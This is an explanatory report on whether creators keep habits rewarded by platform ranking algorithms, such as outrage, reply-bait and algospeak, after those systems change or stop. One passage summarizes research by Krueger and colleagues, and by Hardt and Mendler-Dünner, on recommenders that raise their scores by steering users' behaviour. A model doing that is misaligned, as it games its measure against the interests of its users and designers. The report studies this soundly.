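# Do people keep serving a ranking algorithm's goals after it is switched off?

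## What ranking systems optimize and what it means to internalize an objective

A ranking system is software that decides which posts, videos or articles each person sees on a platform, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all run one. People who make content for these platforms, from hobbyists to newspaper editors, watch what spreads, and many of them change how they write, speak and present their work in response. This report is about how much of that learned behaviour goes away when a platform replaces or retires its ranking system, or when people leave the platform.

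In this report, an optimizer is any system that repeatedly selects whatever scores highest on some measure, and that measure is its objective. Ranking systems are optimizers. So are headline tests, in which a newsroom shows different headlines to randomly chosen readers and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. A producer is anyone whose work an optimizer will score.

### How a feed gets its order

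The big platforms' systems are more alike than different, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). No platform can examine every available post in the time it takes a page to load, so a fast, rough first step narrows the supply to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the person is to like each candidate, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. These predictions are based mostly on records of how similar people responded to similar posts. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, adds up the results for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals. It then makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific author from filling the feed.

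X, formerly Twitter, has published code that shows this design. Its documentation describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. In August 2026 X released the weights too, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relayed the news from TechCrunch. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned reading of that release, counts about sixty separate predictions for every post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report to the moderators −234. Each weight multiplies the chance that one viewer will take that action, not a count of past actions, and the chance of a report is usually tiny because reports are rare. Some users therefore misread the weights when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

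An invented example shows how much a ranking depends on its weights. Suppose a cyclist's feed has two candidates, a guide to mending a puncture and a post arguing for compulsory helmets. The model predicts more clicks for the guide and more comments for the argument. A click has a weight of 1 throughout.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment weighs 1 | Score if a comment weighs 10 |
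|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puncture guide | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Helmet argument | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

With equal weights, the guide ranks above the argument. The order flips at a comment weight of 4, so at a weight of 10 the argument ranks first. Although neither the posts nor the cyclist has changed, someone who earns a living from bicycle videos now has a reason to make fewer guides and start more arguments.

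The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* notes that platforms often adjust such weights. In 2023, a reply that drew an answer from the post's author had 75 times the weight of a retweet, according to NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*. Peter Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update* reports that in X's published code, the penalty on a predicted "not interested" response rose from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 in December. Researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) objected that an earlier release, in January, did little to help them understand the feed. The August release included the weights, but outsiders still cannot check that the live system uses them.

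### Why the objective is a proxy

Clicks, comments and watch time are proxies for something harder to observe, such as whether a person found a post worth the time it took. Part of their appeal is commercial. According to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay, session length, engagement and return visits represent attention that a platform can sell to advertisers. These signals are also abundant. YouTube researchers explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views instead of thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more completed views.

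Narayanan objects that such data capture impulse better than judgement. A viewer may swipe past a doctor's reminder about flu shots, linger on an angry video and regret it later, but the system records only the swipe and the lingering. Slow effects are even harder to detect. Platforms can run A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else, to learn within days whether the change makes people open the app more. But they can rarely run a test for the six months someone might need to decide that the app has done them no good.

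A proxy can still be useful. An objective is misaligned when it departs from what users or the public would want on reflection, and click records are not enough to determine what that is. Facebook's experience suggests how an objective can become misaligned. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by a score it called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated aim of showing people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. A reshare had 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 Facebook realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high. Narayanan thinks posts written to provoke comments probably did even better after that, but has no internal documents to confirm it.

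A later episode is better evidence of misalignment because Facebook had a second measure to compare with the first. In early 2021 it surveyed users about which posts were good or bad for the world and trained a model on their answers. Posts with wide reach were more often judged bad. The first successful version of the model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. Survey answers are also a proxy, but they are closer to a considered opinion than a swipe is.

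Other cases are less clear. The University of Michigan Alumni Association's *Why Social Media Algorithms Send You Posts You Don’t Like* (2026) introduces research on how engagement ranking can amplify posts that clash with users' beliefs. Some people would, on reflection, want fewer of these posts. Others might value seeing views they reject, provided the posts were not chosen because they were likely to annoy them.

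### Raising the score by changing people

So far we have assumed that users stay the same while the system ranks posts for them. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, have worried about what happens when users change too. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can improve because it gets better at predicting its users, or because the users change and become easier to predict. For example, inflammatory posts might drive moderate readers away and leave an audience with more uniform tastes. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. Such a shift can be harmless or even desirable, as when a collision alarm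 leads to fewer collisions. It becomes a problem when it improves a system's performance in ways the designers never wanted.

No one has to program a system to do this. In the simplest of their experiments, a model had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so the right guess for both was zero. The researchers designed the task so that guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable on the next step, and therefore easier to predict. Models trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this effect. Then the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth of a group of models with copies of the best, and in some runs the models exploited the effect heavily. The measure of success had not changed, but selection now took account of later results, which earlier guesses had influenced.

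In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the possibility of drift into the simulation, so the result shows how a training method can exploit malleable users but doesn't establish how malleable real users are. They tried to prevent the drift by rotating models among separate copies of the environment, so that no model would benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but did poorly in the recommender.

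Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, put the two routes to a better score into one equation. Let θ stand for a predictive model and D(θ) for the data that people generate once a platform deploys it. If model φ is in use now and θ replaces it, the new model's error on the data it brings about is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the error on people as they behave today, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing it "learning". The bracketed term is the change in that error caused by people's response, and pushing it below zero is "steering".

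An off switch would also have to rely on an assumption in the basic form of their framework, that D is stateless. This means that a given model always produces the same data, whatever ran before it, so a platform that went from φ to θ and back to φ would get D(φ) again. But people have memories, and if their behavior depends on past systems as well as the present one, going back to φ produces something other than D(φ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe statelessness as a simplification, and researchers have proposed many extensions of the basic model.

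The same reasoning applies to producers, because the posts in a feed are inputs just as the readers are. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) models producers as players competing for a limited pool of attention under a fixed algorithm. The game is at equilibrium when no producer can gain exposure by changing their content while the others keep theirs the same. The producers in the model are rational and fully informed, and they care only about exposure, so they would have no reason to keep a style that stopped earning it, though real producers might keep it anyway.

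### When a behaviour counts as internalized

Internalization means continuing a behaviour that an optimizer once rewarded, in settings where the optimizer no longer rewards or enforces it. This definition covers only conduct, so a person can meet it without approving of the behaviour or sharing the objective behind it. For example, a writer might still end every post with a question years after leaving a platform where questions drew comments, even if they don't care about comments.

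While a ranking system is running, complying with its objective looks the same as internalizing it. For example, a video maker may say "unalive" instead of "kill" to avoid a penalty, a practice known as algospeak. If they drop the word wherever no penalty applies, they were only complying, but fear of the ranking system is a poor explanation if they also use it in conversation with a friend. Beliefs matter too, because a video maker who has not heard that a penalty has ended will keep avoiding it, and may stop once they find out.

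A behaviour can also continue because it is still rewarded. Suppose an editor moves from a newspaper that tests its headlines to one that does not, and keeps writing in the same style. If readers still click on those headlines and the new employer still counts the clicks, the editor is responding to present incentives. The same is true of a creator who posts the same clip to a second platform with a similar ranking formula. To conclude that someone has internalized an objective, an observer needs a setting where these other rewards are also missing, or evidence that the person continues the behaviour even when it leaves them worse off.

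The distinction between internalizing an objective and responding to a current reward is less clear when the remaining reward is meeting other people's expectations. Suppose everyone in a newsroom learned to write headlines under the same test, and each now keeps to the style partly because the others do and expect it. Each has a current reason to conform, so none of them need have internalized anything, but the newsroom as a whole has still kept the style it learned under the test.

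### Switched off, redirected or out of reach

An optimizer can stop rewarding a person's behaviour in three ways: the platform switches the optimizer off, the platform gives it a different objective, or the person goes somewhere it doesn't operate.

In principle, switching off the ranking algorithm is the cleanest test of whether people have internalized its goals. If a platform replaced its ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, the old score would no longer determine who sees what, so it could not be sustaining any behaviour that lasted. Something else might be, since a chronological feed favours people who post often, and Narayanan points out that such feeds also have rich-get-richer effects. Platforms also have commercial reasons not to switch ranking off completely. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced ranking,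 its users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in their feeds.

Researchers can more easily switch ranking off for a sample of readers, as in an experiment on X's feed. They can then learn how ranking affects readers, but much less about how it affects producers, who keep making posts for everyone still using the ranked feed. Hron and colleagues note that A/B tests are poorly suited to measuring producers' responses because a platform cannot easily assign producers to separate treatment groups and producers often take time to adapt. A style that is still common a week after ranking is switched off may therefore be declining as producers adapt.

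Changing a ranking system's objective tests whether behaviour follows the reward. If producers who fished for comments stop soon after comments lose their weight, compliance is the likely explanation. If they carry on, they may have a habit, they may not know about the change, or the new formula may still reward the same posts in another way, as Facebook's did when it cut the weight on reshares but kept the weight on comments high. X may offer a sharper test. According to Mick, the company now labels posts that push people to reply, and its documentation says that predicted replies do not count when the system ranks a labelled post in the home feed. One switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be live yet. If it is, any reply-bait that persists no longer earns the points for predicted replies that once made it worthwhile. Even so, a change of objective cannot show how people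 would behave without an optimizer, because they soon adapt to the new objective.

A person can escape a platform's ranking by quitting, or by speaking or writing somewhere the ranking does not apply, such as a classroom or a private letter. This gives the most direct evidence about an individual, who keeps everything learned on the platform but no longer receives its rewards. However, people who quit differ from people who stay, perhaps because they already disliked the habits, and their new audience may be mostly old followers with the same tastes. The ranking also keeps running for everyone else. Even if a creator who leaves YouTube soon drops the YouTube manner, those who remain might not drop it if YouTube turned its ranking off.

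## How creators and journalists learn what a ranking system rewards

Most platforms do not publish their ranking formulas, and few creators or journalists have ever read one, so they learn from results. A creator publishes something, looks at the numbers, guesses why they were high or low, and changes the next piece to suit the guess. An editor who watches clicks on a newsroom dashboard does the same with headlines.

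Suppose someone's bicycle videos usually get 2,000 viewers and about 100 likes, a rate of 5 per cent. One week they make a video arguing for compulsory helmets. The ranking system shows it to 10,000 people, and 3 per cent of them like it, which makes 300 likes. A smaller share of viewers liked this video, but the total tripled, because a like count depends on how many people the ranking system shows a video to as well as on how they respond. A creator can therefore learn to serve a ranking system's objective while believing that they are learning what their audience likes.

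The guess about what earned the likes is the weakest step in the loop, because the likes are for the video as a whole, and the helmet video may also have had a shorter title and better sound. Some people hardly guess and gradually do more of whatever earned likes. Others accept an explanation from colleagues, copy a successful rival or deliberately try to exploit the ranking system. One person may do all of these, but they give different reasons to expect a behaviour to stop when the ranking does.

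### Learning from likes

Psychologists describe the drift towards rewarded behaviour with a rule from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn by trial and error:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the reward, counted here in likes, that a person currently expects from one kind of post, and r is the reward that the latest post of that kind earned. The difference, r − Q, is the prediction error, or surprise. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that is added to Q. The arrow means that the result replaces the old Q. The person then tends to make more of the kind of post with the higher Q.

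If the bicycle creator expected 100 likes from a helmet argument, got 300 and has an α of 0.2, the new expectation is 140. A second argument with 300 likes raises it to 172. If these videos then went back to 100 likes, each new one would remove a fifth of the remaining excess over 100, and after ten videos about 11 per cent of it would be left. People who learned only in this way would soon unlearn what a ranking system rewarded once the rewards stopped, as long as they kept making the videos and looking at the likes.

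Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether real posting follows a rule of this family. They had more than a million posts by 4,168 people, about half of whom used Instagram and the rest forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated each post like a laboratory rat's press on a lever, with likes in place of food, and modelled how past likes affect the time between posts. Their prediction error is

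δ = R − C/t − R̄t

Here R is the number of likes on a post, t is the time between posts, C is the effort of posting, and R̄ is a running average of the person's net reward. The middle term is the strain of posting in quick succession, and the last is the reward the person gives up by waiting. After each post, R̄ changes by αδ. When C is 0 and t is 1, this update is the same as the Q rule.

The learning model described about 70 per cent of the Instagram users better than a model in which each person posts at a fixed average pace. Instagram users waited about 18 per cent (some eight hours) less between posts when their running average was high than when it was low. On the forums the difference was 8 to 18 per cent. People could post faster while getting more likes for other reasons, such as having better pictures from a holiday, so Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment. They had 176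 people post memes for 25 minutes and controlled the likes. Participants waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

People differ in how strongly they respond to feedback. In the Instagram data of *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (2024), adolescents had a higher learning rate than adults. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models of 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined reward learning with habit, which in these models means keeping to one's recent pace regardless of likes. They also fitted better than Lindström's model. People who posted more often relied slightly more on habit. A steady pace could also come from a work schedule, but the finding is a reason not to assume that frequent posters adjust after every post.

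These models cover when people post, but the question here is mostly what they post. The best evidence on that concerns moral outrage. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained software to recognize outrage in tweets and ran it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and half about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane. Twice the usual likes and shares on someone's outraged tweets predicted 2 to 3 per cent more outrage from that person the next day. This estimate allows for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had and how their other tweets did.

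That is a small effect, though a person may go through the loop hundreds of times a year. It was smaller still among people with long histories on Twitter, perhaps because they had already done most of their learning. Brady and colleagues also found that a better response than expected predicted more outrage in both groups, but a worse one predicted less outrage only among the Kavanaugh tweeters. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more easily than they notice missing likes. If so, people would unlearn a rewarded style more slowly than the Q rule implies after a ranking system is switched off, because they would have to notice that likes were missing. Turner and colleagues found little sign of this asymmetry in how people in general time their posts, although frequent posters reacted less to disappointing results.

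To test cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants tried to collect likes by choosing thirty times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. When outrage earned more likes, they chose it more often as they went along. In the second experiment, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. Participants knew that likes were the goal, so the experiments don't measure how much people care about likes when nobody asks them to. The results do suggest that the same kind of learning can make people calmer when calm posts earn more likes.

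### Folk theories, gossip and paid advice

Most producers also have explanations for their results. A folk theory is a user's informal, usually untested belief about how an algorithm works. *Managing Visibility on YouTube through Algorithmic Gossip* (Bishop, 2019) reviews several studies of such beliefs. DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, among others, showed that ordinary users build working theories without technical knowledge. Taina Bucher observed that people often start theorizing when a recommendation is uncannily accurate or badly wrong. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues found that Facebook users' beliefs about the algorithm could affect their behavior. Kelley Cotter studied Instagram influencers, some of whom used bots to simulate contact with followers because they believed interaction would make them more visible.

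Bishop thought this research had paid too little attention to how professionals build theories together. She spent three years following British beauty vloggers, online and at industry events, and interviewed ten of them. She uses the term "algorithmic gossip" for knowledge about algorithms that people put together by talking to each other. One vlogger, Amy, got most of hers from "disgruntled friends and acquaintances". The Internet Creators Guild, a creators' association, had a more formal version, a log of platform changes compiled from members' experiences. YouTube had confirmed none of them. Membership cost $75 to $500 a year, and many vloggers told Bishop they could not afford it. The gossip encouraged vloggers to upload often and to make conventionally feminine beauty videos.

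Some consultants sell their theories of how ranking systems work. In *Algorithmic experts* (2020), Bishop studies two American consultants: Matthew Patrick, whose YouTube channel had 11 million subscribers, and Matt Gielen, who co-wrote an article on reverse engineering YouTube's algorithm. Both presented their advice as the product of experiments. Bishop calls this advice "algorithmic lore" because it combined data, theory and assumption into one story about how the system works.

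Lore can include judgements that are not part of the ranking system. In 2011 and 2012, when YouTube's system rewarded clicks, a group of women known as the Reply Girls drew millions of views with thumbnails that showed their cleavage. Other users complained of spam, and YouTube began to give watch time more weight than clicks. Patrick later taught the episode as a story about YouTube finding a better way to tell good videos from bad ones. But watch time measures only how long people stay. A creator who took the lesson from Patrick would also have learned an opinion about which videos are good, and that opinion could easily outlast the next change of objective.

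Creators can hold a folk theory about an algorithm without acting on it. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, asked 584 creators to imagine a post with about 100 comments, ten of which subtly belittled their gender, race, religion or another part of their identity. The creators rated how much each of three responses would help the post with recommendation algorithms, using a seven-point scale. They rated replying highest at 4.58, followed by ignoring the comments at 4.23 and deleting them at 4.05. They also leaned towards thinking that hateful comments help a post spread. Their belief about replying has some basis, at least for Twitter in 2023, when the ranking algorithm gave heavy weight to replies that the post's author answered.

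Yet creators were no more likely to say they would choose a response if they expected it to please the algorithm. They were more likely to choose one that they expected to protect them emotionally or make them look good to their audience. The scenario was hypothetical, and creators may follow the algorithm more readily when choosing a title than when facing abuse. Still, surveys of what creators believe probably overstate how much of their behaviour a ranking system controls.

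### Copying what succeeds

Newcomers can pick up a style by copying successful people in their field, without a theory of what works or any likes of their own. On a platform with a ranked feed, the system has already selected the posts they see by placing high-scoring ones first. Newcomers who copy those posts therefore learn what the system rewards, even if they have never looked at their own numbers.

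The direct evidence again comes from Brady and colleagues. On Twitter, people with more ideologically extreme friends and followers expressed more outrage, even after allowing for how extreme they were themselves, and were less sensitive to likes. But outraged people may seek out extreme company, and the researchers used ideology as a stand-in for outrage because measuring outrage in the histories of about 27 million friends and followers would have taken too much computing. Their experiments avoid both problems. Before the thirty choices, participants scrolled through twelve tweets from what they believed was their new network. Some participants saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, while the others saw none.

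In their first choice, before they had received any likes, participants who had seen an outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by about five to one, while those who had seen a neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by less than two to one. Later likes changed the outraged-feed group's choices less, perhaps because that group had less left to learn. The outraged tweets in the feed also displayed more likes than the neutral ones, and participants had instructions to work out what the network preferred. So the experiments don't separate copying what is common from copying what is popular, though the two usually occur together on a real platform.

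Someone who copies a success cannot tell which part of it mattered. Suppose a cookery channel does well because its recipes are good, and its host happens to open each video by tapping a pan. Imitators may copy the tapping along with the recipes, or instead of them, since tapping is easier. Once enough channels do this, a newcomer sees that nearly every successful host taps a pan. The hosts can all keep doing it without knowing whether the ranking system ever favoured it. If the platform then changed its ranking, they would have no particular reason to stop.

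### Working the system on purpose

Other people adapt knowingly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied this in listeners, who shape their own recommendations, rather than in creators. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people in five-minute listening sessions. After a warm-up, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave a third group no information. The player actually chose every song at random.

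People who thought likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, and those who thought listening time counted rated 6.4. The researchers also led some people to expect personal recommendations at the end, and others to think they were helping to study the public's taste. Those expecting recommendations rated 3.6 more songs. They also clicked more on controls the instructions had never mentioned, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

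In Cen and colleagues' model, a strategic user may give up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. With no later recommendations to influence, the same user does what they enjoy most. This behaviour should therefore end when the ranking is switched off, but only if users know that it has been. In the experiment, changing only what people believed changed how they behaved. In a survey afterwards, 47 per cent of participants described such strategies on platforms they used, as classified by ChatGPT. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk.

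Producers have more at stake. Hron and colleagues recall that in 2018 BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, raised the alarm about a Facebook update that was boosting junk and divisive content, and that the same update led to more negative political messaging in Poland. Their exposure game is a way to work out such consequences before a platform launches a change. Each consumer is a point c that stands for their tastes, and each producer i picks a point sᵢ that stands for their content. The closer the two are in direction, the higher the system's score for the match, written ⟨c, sᵢ⟩. The chance that the system shows this consumer the work of producer i is

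pᵢ(c) = exp(⟨c, sᵢ⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨c, sⱼ⟩/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all producers, and a producer's total exposure is the average of pᵢ(c) over all consumers. The temperature τ controls how evenly the system spreads exposure. When τ is near zero, people see almost nothing but their best match. As τ rises, they see more of everything else, which a platform may want in order to learn how people respond to unfamiliar work.

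Suppose that half of an audience cares only about cycling and half only about cooking, and that four producers all make videos that mix the two equally. Each gets 25 per cent of the exposure. If one of them switches to pure cycling videos, and every point is at distance 1 from the origin, the formula gives that producer 43 per cent when τ is 0.1, because the system sends them most of the cycling fans. When τ is 1 they get only 22.5 per cent, because they lose more exposure among cooking fans than they gain among cycling fans. An engineer who raises τ to help the system explore therefore also makes specialists worse off. Hron and colleagues prove more generally that such a system rewards specialization when it explores little and broad appeal when it explores a lot.

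Once such a game reaches equilibrium, the content shows what the algorithm rewards, whether or not the platform intended it. Hron and colleagues computed such equilibria for recommenders trained on film and music data. However, some exposure games have no equilibrium in which each producer sticks to one kind of content. Producers in those games could keep reacting to one another indefinitely, so what they were doing when a platform changed its algorithm would be only temporary.

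Hron and colleagues also assume that the model's fully informed producers can place their content exactly where they want it, and admit that this is perhaps their least realistic assumption. They defend it by noting that popular YouTubers have detailed analytics, watch their rivals and experiment constantly. An equilibrium is therefore best read as where producers would end up if they learned the right lessons.

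### How people learn the wrong lesson

Creators and journalists often don't learn what a ranking system rewards. The first problem is noise, which can make a useless trick, such as posting at seven minutes past the hour, appear to work. If 1,000 creators each try it on three videos, and each video has an even chance of beating that creator's usual numbers, about 125 of them will see it succeed all three times. Those creators have a success to tell their friends about, while the others have little to report, so word of the false success will tend to spread further than word of the failures.

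A person learning by the Q rule has a similar problem, because Q keeps moving with the latest results even if a style's true value never changes. With an α of 0.2, Q's random swings are about a third as large as the swings in likes from post to post, and with an α of 0.5 they are more than half as large. A lower α gives steadier beliefs but makes a person slower to notice a real change. Newsrooms can remove some of this confusion by testing headlines on randomly chosen readers, but an individual creator cannot remove it by comparing this week's video with last week's.

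The second problem is that platforms hide their rules and change them. Duffy and Meisner (2023), in *Platform governance at the margins*, describe creators as beholden to "inscrutable" systems that can determine whether they are seen. YouTube has a reason to keep its rules secret, since creators who knew them could game them. Amy told Bishop that when creators noticed a disruption, YouTube's stance was that "it's not happening", but such denials don't settle much. A creator whose views have halved can't easily tell a hidden rule change from an unlucky month. Even a correct lesson may be out of date by the time it reaches other creators through consultants' talks and group chats.

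People may therefore internalize a goal that differs from the ranking system's actual objective. Some creators avoid words that no system ever penalized, and others keep to posting schedules that never earned them extra views. Switching off the system removes its actual rewards, but these habits never depended on those rewards.

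## Algospeak and penalties that may not exist

Lorenz (2022), in *Internet 'algospeak' is changing our language in real time*, introduced Washington Post readers to algospeak, coded wording such as "unalive" for "dead" and "SA" for "sexual assault". Evading censors with wordplay is much older. The linguist Adam Aleksic, who published a book on the subject in 2025, gives a Chinese example in Reuters' *Algospeak*. Internet users called censorship "harmony", after the government's goal of a harmonious society. When censors blocked that word, users switched to "river crab", which sounds nearly the same in Chinese, and then to "aquatic product".

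Those users were avoiding censors who blocked words, but people who write "unalive" often don't know whether any system penalizes "kill". This makes algospeak hard to undo by changing a platform's rules, because the rule people are trying to avoid may not exist.

### How people disguise a word

Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois who studied algospeak on TikTok with Alexia Fawcett, described its main forms to Yates (2024) in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*. People misspell words ("ghey" for "gay"), replace them with emoji (an ear of corn for "porn"), or substitute other expressions ("blank google doc" for a white person). One term arose partly by accident, when users wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian" and TikTok's text-to-speech voice read it as "le dollar bean". After a lesbian couple posted a video containing the mistake,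 other lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves.

The way a word is disguised affects where it can spread. Nobody can pronounce the asterisk in "k*ll", so that spelling is likely to stay in writing, while "unalive" works as well in conversation as in a caption. But substitute words like this are harder for outsiders to follow. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages, and TikTok has flagged some of its videos on drug policy and extremism almost immediately. Erika Marzano, the broadcaster's audience development manager, explains in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that her team therefore alters words with symbols, numbers and asterisks and avoids euphemisms, which can be specific to one language or group.

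### Why creators say they do it

Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used coded words. To find them, the researchers compiled 70 coded terms, searched TikTok for them and wrote to 198 people whose videos used one. The creators they interviewed had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about sex education, comedy, books and pole dancing, among other subjects. The creators said they used coded words mainly to stop TikTok from removing or hiding harmless videos that broke none of its published rules. They also wanted viewers to find and understand the videos, so they needed words that people would recognize but TikTok's software would not.

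Many creators had learned to use algospeak by trial and error. One made educational videos about sexual assault. TikTok removed a video that showed the word "harassment" on screen, citing harassment or bullying, but left up others that disguised the word. Another creator posted a video about LGBTQ+ issues eleven times, and TikTok recommended it to viewers only on the last attempt, by which time it contained a lot of algospeak.

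All 19 participants had fewer problems when they used coded words. This is weak evidence that the words helped, because someone who posts a video eleven times may succeed once by chance. Steen and colleagues also recruited only people who used algospeak, so they probably didn't hear from anyone who had written "suicide" for years without trouble. Even within this group, beliefs differed. One creator talked openly about abortion rights and was surprised that others thought TikTok was checking for the word.

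When the researchers searched TikTok for "sewer slide", which sounds like "suicide", and two other terms, it showed a helpline or a reminder of its rules instead of videos. Its search tool therefore already recognized some coded words in 2022. Several creators expected the moderation software to eventually recognize "seggs" as "sex" too, and some responded by inventing new words, whispering or using gestures. People who expect this have a reason to keep extending the code even if no system ever penalized the original word.

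### What platforms deny and what they have done

YouTube told BBC News, for *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), that it "does not have a list of banned or restricted words". Meta and TikTok also dismissed such lists as a myth. All three companies say that they remove or suppress only posts that break their published rules, and that they always notify the user.

Creators have reasons to suspect that platforms penalize some posts. Documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress users who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+. In 2023 TikTok admitted it had a secret "heating" button that made chosen videos go viral. Meta openly reduced the reach of political posts between 2023 and 2025. Investigations by the BBC and Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users and pro-Palestinian content after the Hamas attacks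 of October 2023. Meta conceded that it makes mistakes but denied suppressing anyone deliberately.

In these episodes, companies changed the reach of particular people and subjects, which is different from penalizing a word. If a platform's software or moderators judge a whole video, swapping one word may achieve nothing. TikTok once removed several of the comedian Alex Pearlman's videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in a single day. It didn't tell him which sentence had broken a rule, so he had to guess whether the name had caused the removals. Pearlman started calling Epstein "the Island Man", although he says much of his audience won't know who that is.

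Researchers could test such a guess by posting many pairs of videos, identical except for one word, from similar accounts in random order, and comparing how many people the platform showed them to. The investigations BBC News describes examined users and subjects, not single words. Calhoun also pointed out to Yates that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether writing "kill" reduces a video's audience.

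Even a fair comparison of a coded post with a plain one can mislead, because viewers may enjoy the code. In 2025, people posting about protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids called them a "music festival" to stop platforms from suppressing the news. Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were suppressing it. In his account, viewers engaged more with the coded videos because they enjoyed being in on the secret, so the ranking system spread those videos further than plain ones, and people took this as proof of censorship. A creator who compared the two kinds of video would have been right that the code word brought more viewers, but wrong to infer that the ranking system was penalizing the plain word.

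One penalty for words is well documented, but it concerns money. YouTube's *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates* records that from November 2022, profanity in the title, the thumbnail or the first seven seconds could cost a video its ad revenue. YouTube softened the penalty for the opening seconds in March 2023, and in July 2025 it made even strong profanity there eligible for ads. According to Tubefilter (2025), creators objected less to the policy than to how little notice and explanation they got. Some said they had lost revenue before they knew the rule existed. Anyone who watched that happen could easily suspect similar rules about other words, or about recommendations. Disguising a swear word in a title or thumbnail did not avoid the penalty, though, since YouTube had clarified in June 2020 that deliberate misspellings also led to limited ads or none.

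### Altered captions in 200,913 videos

Interviews can't establish how common algospeak is. In *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, Zhao (2026) measured one form of it in Chinese film recaps, videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot over clips from the film. Zhao found 96 YouTube channels that specialized in them and downloaded 200,913 videos from before 2025. Of the channels, 73 also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with many more followers there.

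The captions in these videos are part of the video image, so Zhao used software to read them. A language model then picked out words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters. One caption, for example, kept the first character of *jingling* ("elf") and replaced the second with the letter L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand, which left a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. This count is a lower bound because it leaves out emoji, euphemisms and skipped words.

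About 80 per cent of the channels and 15 per cent of the videos altered at least one word. Rates varied by topic:

| Topic | Times altered | Share of uses altered |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Ghosts | 3,353 | 3.1% |
| Luxury | 1,898 | 2.8% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.4% |
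| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| The state | 1,599 | 1.8% |
| Crime | 3,241 | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.2% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.1% |

Most channels use algospeak, but sparingly. Across all topics, including a miscellaneous group, creators altered about 2.7 per cent of the uses of these words. They altered even words for killing only about 6 per cent of the time. The habit varied between channels, and about 30 per cent of them altered more than a tenth of these words.

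The entry for "most" and "first" is the strangest, since neither word is violent or rude. China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin applies that rule to merchants. Film narrators seem to have begun following it when they describe plots.

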